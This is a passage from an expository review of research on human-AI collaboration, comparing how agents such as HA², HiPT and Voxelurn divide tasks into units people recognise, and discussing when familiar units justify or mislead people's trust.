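| Original kitchens, unfamiliar artificial partners, FCP training | 133.0 | 157.0 |
| Altered kitchens, copy of itself as partner, BCP training | 10.6 | 111.9 |
| Altered kitchens, copy of itself as partner, FCP training | 8.7 | 127.3 |

With unfamiliar artificial partners, HA² scored 47.9 percent more than BCP and 18.0 percent more than FCP. But more than two-thirds of the improvement over FCP came from one of the five kitchens, where FCP's scores varied widely between training runs. In the kitchen where an agent can't score without its partner's help, neither version of HA² gained more than five points.

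The researchers then tested the agents with people. After exclusions, 47 people compared BCP with its HA² counterpart, and 24 compared FCP with its counterpart. Teams with HA² scored at least 18.3 percent more. People preferred HA² to BCP in 58 percent of comparisons and to FCP in 65 percent. These majorities are modest, and the comparisons were not all independent because each person could compare the agents in all five kitchens. In both studies, people also rated HA² as more understandable, cooperative and intelligent.

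Each altered kitchen was an original layout with two tiles swapped. In these kitchens, BCP and FCP almost stopped scoring, while HA² scored more than ten times as much. This is good evidence that HA² can cope with a rearranged kitchen. But each agent played with a copy of itself and not with a person, so the test doesn't show that HA² can cope with a rearranged kitchen when its partner plays differently.

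### Whether the units have to be human

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues attribute HA²'s success to a task structure that people share. But their experiments compared agents that had a hierarchy with agents that had none, so the benefit may come from having any hierarchy, whether or not people share it. HA²'s worker also gets an extra layer on its map of the kitchen, which marks every place where it can complete its subtask. That layer could make a moved pot easier to find, regardless of how the partner thinks about the task.

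A better control would be an agent with the same two networks, number of units and marked destinations, but with the task divided at unfamiliar points. One unit might start halfway to the onion dispenser and end halfway to the pot. If HA² outperformed this agent when working with people but not with artificial partners, the familiar units would be the likely reason. If the two did equally well with people, the benefit would seem to come from having a hierarchy.

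It is also unclear whether people use the same subtasks as HA². The researchers took the subtasks from the game's controls and did not ask players how they divide the work. A button press is a natural boundary between subtasks, as is passing through a door, but players may think in larger units such as "fill the pot". HA²'s manager can also choose a new subtask at every time step, so a subtask is less like a stored routine than a goal that is constantly updated.

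Loo, Gong and Meghjani (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration*, built HiPT, an earlier agent that learned its own hierarchy. Its upper level chooses among four to six ways of playing and keeps to each for 20 to 40 steps. The agent gets an extra reward for making these ways of playing differ. In games with 72 people, HiPT scored an average of 19 points more than an FCP agent trained with the same artificial partners. An agent can therefore benefit from hierarchy when playing with people even if nobody has given it human subtasks.

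Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that HA² scored an average of 165 with people and HiPT scored 131, although HiPT had 15 times as much practice. But the two scores come from studies with different players, networks and training partners, and such differences can change scores substantially. When its partner was a model of a human player, FCP scored 157 in the original study but only about 123 in the version by Loo and colleagues, who used fewer training partners and encouraged more varied styles. That 34-point gap is larger than the 23-point gap between HA² and HiPT on the same test.

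It is safer to compare each agent with the FCP agent from its own study. By that measure, HiPT gained 19 points with people and HA² at least 25. Subtasks supplied by people may explain some of the remaining difference, but comparing HiPT with HA² can't isolate their effect, because the agents also use different kinds of units. HiPT's units are responses to different kinds of partner, while HA²'s are parts of the task.

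### Working out which subtask a partner is doing

Two cooks with the same list of subtasks may both go to chop the tomato. In similar kitchens, *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested *Bayesian Delegation*, a method that lets an agent infer who is doing what from how everyone moves. Each agent starts with the recipe's subtasks, such as chopping the tomato, chopping the lettuce and putting both on a plate. It then considers every way of allocating the available subtasks to the cooks, including having two cooks share one.

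P(allocation | actions) ∝ P(allocation) × ∏ P(actions at step *t* | allocation)

The prior favours subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly and excludes any that can't start yet. For each cook, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*βQ*), where *Q* measures how much the action helps with the cook's subtask and *β* sets how efficient the agent expects others to be.

Suppose a partner is equally likely to be going for the tomato or the lettuce, and is three times as likely to step towards the lettuce if it plans to chop the lettuce rather than the tomato. After two such steps, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the lettuce, so the agent is 90 percent sure of its partner's goal. It then plans its own moves around the most probable allocation of tasks.

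The cooks can finish a salad in three ways: combine the chopped vegetables before plating them, plate the lettuce first, or plate the tomato first. In a kitchen where neither cook can do everything alone, they also have to settle on the same order. Agents that didn't update their beliefs often got stuck, each holding something and neither putting it down for the other to collect.

Pairs using Bayesian Delegation finished in an average of 35 steps, compared with 71 for pairs in which each agent took the subtask it could finish soonest. When partners of other types were included, the advantage of updating from a well-chosen prior was much smaller. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps, compared with 48.8 for a version that started with equal probabilities and 50.0 for one that never updated its beliefs. The two agents that could not plan to share a subtask needed more than 62. With unfamiliar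 partners, being able to consider joint work seems to have mattered more than the details of the inference.

The researchers also asked 45 people to watch six scenes and judge what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the four alternatives did, but no one played alongside it.

The method works only if the agent's list of subtasks includes the ones its partner uses. Suppose Carla hands over a pan of uncooked butter and flour, and the agent's list contains only Anna's version of the roux. The agent has to explain Carla's actions with a subtask from its own list, so it may conclude that the roux is finished. The agent also has trouble with parts of a shared subtask. If it passes lettuce over a counter for its partner to chop, it can't tell that its share of the work is done.

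### Training in a human-like preference

A designer can list subtasks only for a task that someone has already analysed. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to give neural networks a bias that would carry over to new examples. To find out which patterns people expect, they showed people 4 × 4 boards of red and white tiles with one tile hidden, and asked what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. Each answer became the tile's colour, and the board then went to another person with a different tile hidden. As in the chains of learners, the boards came to reflect people's shared expectations.

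The researchers kept the 500 most common boards and trained a neural network to fill in hidden tiles on them. The network was more than 99 percent accurate, and the researchers used it to generate a second set of boards. The machine-made boards had about as many red tiles as the originals but were often less regular in ways that matter to people.

In the test, a player had to uncover all the red tiles on a board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on boards that came from people than on machine-made ones. A standard neural network showed the opposite pattern even though it had trained only on boards from people, so it had evidently learned something other than the patterns people rely on.

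Kumar and colleagues then gave the network a second job. While playing, it also had to predict a numerical summary of the hidden board. Training minimised

total loss = loss in the game + *c* × error in predicting the summary,

where *c* sets how much the second job counts. The researchers varied where the summary came from.

| What the agent also learned to predict | Which boards it did better on |
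|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The board itself | No clear difference |
| A computer-written list of the red tiles' positions | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | People's |
| Programs without learned chunks | No clear difference |
| Programs with learned chunks | People's |

The controls help explain why the training worked. People's descriptions made the agent more human-like, but lists of positions didn't, even though they contain everything needed to draw the board. The descriptions were shorter because they used terms such as "U shape". DreamCoder, which wrote the programs, learned a chunk for the same shape. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs, but only when DreamCoder could learn chunks. Abstraction therefore seems to be what made the training work, whether it came in words or in code.

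With this human-like bias, the agent that learned from people's descriptions did better than the standard agent on people's boards but worse on the machine-made ones. A designer would want the bias only if the agent's tasks resemble those that people find natural.

The experiment tested agents alone on uncovering patterns, not on carrying out procedures with a partner. An agent can do as well as people on the same boards without dividing them into the same parts. To test whether agents learn people's divisions, researchers could train Builders on people's instructions for block towers, then test them on towers where "base and post" and "post and bar" save the same number of symbols. People's instructions might still favour one division, so learning from words could produce agreement that learning from programs would not.

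Scaling up is also difficult. Kumar and colleagues note that collecting enough descriptions becomes expensive in larger environments, and that someone must choose suitable program primitives for each new kind of task.

### Getting a useful level from a language model

Large language models have learned from so much human writing that they might choose sensible units of action without extra training. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write high-level actions for simple computer games. Their system, TheoryCoder-2, specifies when each action is possible and what it changes. One planning program then combines the actions into a plan, and another finds the individual moves.

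The prompt includes toy examples unrelated to the games. One defines "eat" as an action that can be done to something not yet eaten and makes it eaten. Ahmed and colleagues call such examples crucial for getting abstractions that are neither too fine nor too coarse. But their two reduced versions of the system removed other components, so the experiments don't show how much the examples contributed. In one of these versions, the model planned in ordinary language instead of code and often mixed high-level actions with unnecessary detail.

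Good units can save a lot of work. TheoryCoder-2 used about 42,000 tokens (words or word pieces) on two levels where it learned to pick up keys and unlock doors. It then used about 2,300 on each of three levels that required both skills, compared with about 45,000 when it started from scratch. It solved two of the three.

A level of abstraction that works well for planning may still be inconvenient for a human partner. In another game, TheoryCoder-2 learned a single "attack" action that covers picking up a wand, aiming it and shooting. A person might treat picking up as a separate action because it is useful with other objects too. Ahmed and colleagues found that the learned abstractions were similar to hand-designed ones in content and performance, but they didn't ask players how they would divide the games. Newer models may need less guidance than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

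### Letting users define the units

An agent can ask a person for their units instead of predicting them. Wang, Ginn and colleagues built Voxelurn, a system in which people type commands to make structures from coloured cubes (*Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, 2017). Voxelurn starts with a programming language of fewer than 100 rules. When a user types something it can't interpret, it asks the user for a definition in terms it already knows.

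One user defined "add palm tree" in three steps: "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here". The first step was itself defined as "add brown top 3 times", which meant "repeat 3 [add brown top]" in the starting language. These definitions form a library in which larger chunks are built from smaller ones. Unlike in DreamCoder, the user decides how to divide a procedure into chunks, so the system doesn't need a compression score to choose among possible divisions.

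The system still has to work out how widely a definition applies. If a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", Voxelurn can infer that the colour, direction and number may all vary. Commands had an average of 8.7 possible interpretations, so Voxelurn often had to show the possible results and let the user choose. Users could not redefine the starting language. Without that rule, "red" could come to mean many different colours, and the confusion spread to other commands.

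Over three days, 42 people built 230 structures and added 2,495 definitions. Of the last 10,000 commands users accepted, 85.9 percent relied on language that users had taught the system. This figure overstates how many procedures they shared, because many definitions were abbreviations or alternative wordings, such as "l" for "select left".

Users seldom adopted one another's more complex concepts, even though the researchers paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used often. This was probably because users could build whatever they liked, and someone who makes a dancer may never need another user's green monster. More complex concepts seem more likely to spread when people repeat similar tasks, as in the block-tower experiment.

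Users also differed in whose definitions suited them. Voxelurn learned to favour some authors' rules and avoid others' for particular users, so the community shared a language but used it in different ways. A similar agent in a kitchen could distinguish Anna's version of "roux" from Carla's, as long as it knew who was speaking.

Later systems loosened some of Voxelurn's restrictions. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (2020) applies the approach to a robotics setting and includes a way for the system to report that it is unsure. *ANPL* (2023) lets people use unrestricted natural language and the general-purpose language Python, and correct their programs much as programmers debug code.

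Definitions take little extra effort if the user needs the result anyway. The average definition in Voxelurn had 6.5 steps, so a user who had just typed those steps needed only one more line to name them and saved five or six lines on the next use. Recognising that a definition is missing is harder, for example when an agent already has its own meaning for "roux". Voxelurn users could reject a wrong result on the screen, but a cook who notices too late that the paste is raw may have to throw the sauce away.

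### Teaching people the machine's units

In some tasks, a machine divides the work better than people do, so it may make more sense for people to adapt. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself rather than by studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its neural network for concepts that people might not know but could learn.

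The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. Some of these directions separated the continuations AlphaZero chose from worse ones it had considered. The researchers kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker version of the network improved after studying examples of it, and novel, meaning that it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

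Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four improved, although they did not learn one of the concepts. Because the grandmasters learned from examples, they could pick up a concept that nobody had named.

Four players are too few to show how well this would work for others, and comparing scores before and after teaching can't fully separate the effect of learning a concept from the effect of practice. Schut and colleagues had already removed concepts that another network could not learn, so the result doesn't mean that people can learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. The players used the concepts to choose moves on their own. Working with AlphaZero would also require them to recognise when it was using a concept and predict what it would do next.

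A collaborative agent with several equally good ways to divide a task could still use the teachability test to choose the one that beginners learn fastest. PACE's Architect does something similar when it stops using chunks that the Builder fails to learn, but only after both have spent time on them. Testing the chunks on an artificial student first could spare people some of that effort, if the student finds the same things difficult as people do.

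### When human-like units are worth the cost

Strong performance may conflict with the use of concepts people recognise. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its superior play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. This drop could mean that the best play relies on unfamiliar concepts, but the network may instead use human concepts early on and then discard information it no longer needs.

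Whether to give up some performance for familiar units depends largely on how long the partnership will last. Suppose a job takes 10 minutes with the machine's own units and 12 with human-like ones, and each misunderstanding wastes 15 minutes. If misunderstandings happen in 30 percent of jobs with the machine's units and 5 percent with human-like ones, the human-like units are faster on average, at 12.75 minutes per job compared with 14.5.

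Suppose that an hour of teaching reduces misunderstandings of the machine's units to 5 percent. The average job then takes 10.75 minutes, two minutes less than with the human-like units, so 30 jobs save as much time as the teaching took. An agent that meets a new partner every day should therefore probably use familiar units, while one that works with the same surgeon or pilot for years could reasonably teach some of its own.

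The agent needs to share human units only at the points where one partner takes over from the other, waits for the other or gives an instruction. Two cooks who exchange only finished sauces, for example, can each divide their own work as they like. HA² already works partly in this way, because its subtasks are familiar to people but its worker has learned its own way of moving between them. An agent that can search with little computation may not need people's subgoals for its own planning, but it could still use them to tell a partner what it will do next.

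### Familiar behaviour and misplaced trust

An agent that acts or explains itself in familiar units can seem easier to understand than it is. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues warn that HA²'s neural networks remain opaque despite its clearer structure, and that people may trust its abilities or intentions too much. A partner who knows that the agent is "putting an onion in the pot" knows its current goal, but not why it chose that subtask or whether it will soon switch to another. The risk grows if the agent plans in its own units and translates them into human ones only for its partner, because the translation may leave out what determined its choice.

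People trusted HA² more than FCP, and it also scored higher, so the extra trust may have been justified. But both agents trained with the imitation of human players got better ratings on every question than their FCP-trained counterparts, even though their scores were generally lower. The ratings came from separate studies, which makes the comparison less certain, but they suggest that people may like a partner for playing in a human way as well as for playing well.

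People can also learn to trust an agent in one setting and then rely on it in another. In one of the altered kitchens, the FCP-trained version of HA² averaged only 21 points, or about one soup per game, even when paired with a copy of itself. A person who had worked with it successfully in the original kitchens would see it use the same subtasks and might have little warning before it failed.

Asking people whether they trust an agent doesn't show whether their trust is justified. A better test would have them play in both kinds of kitchen and predict, before each round, how many soups the team will serve. If human-like subtasks help people understand the agent, their predictions should become more accurate. If the subtasks mainly make the agent seem competent, people will expect too many soups in the kitchens where it fails.
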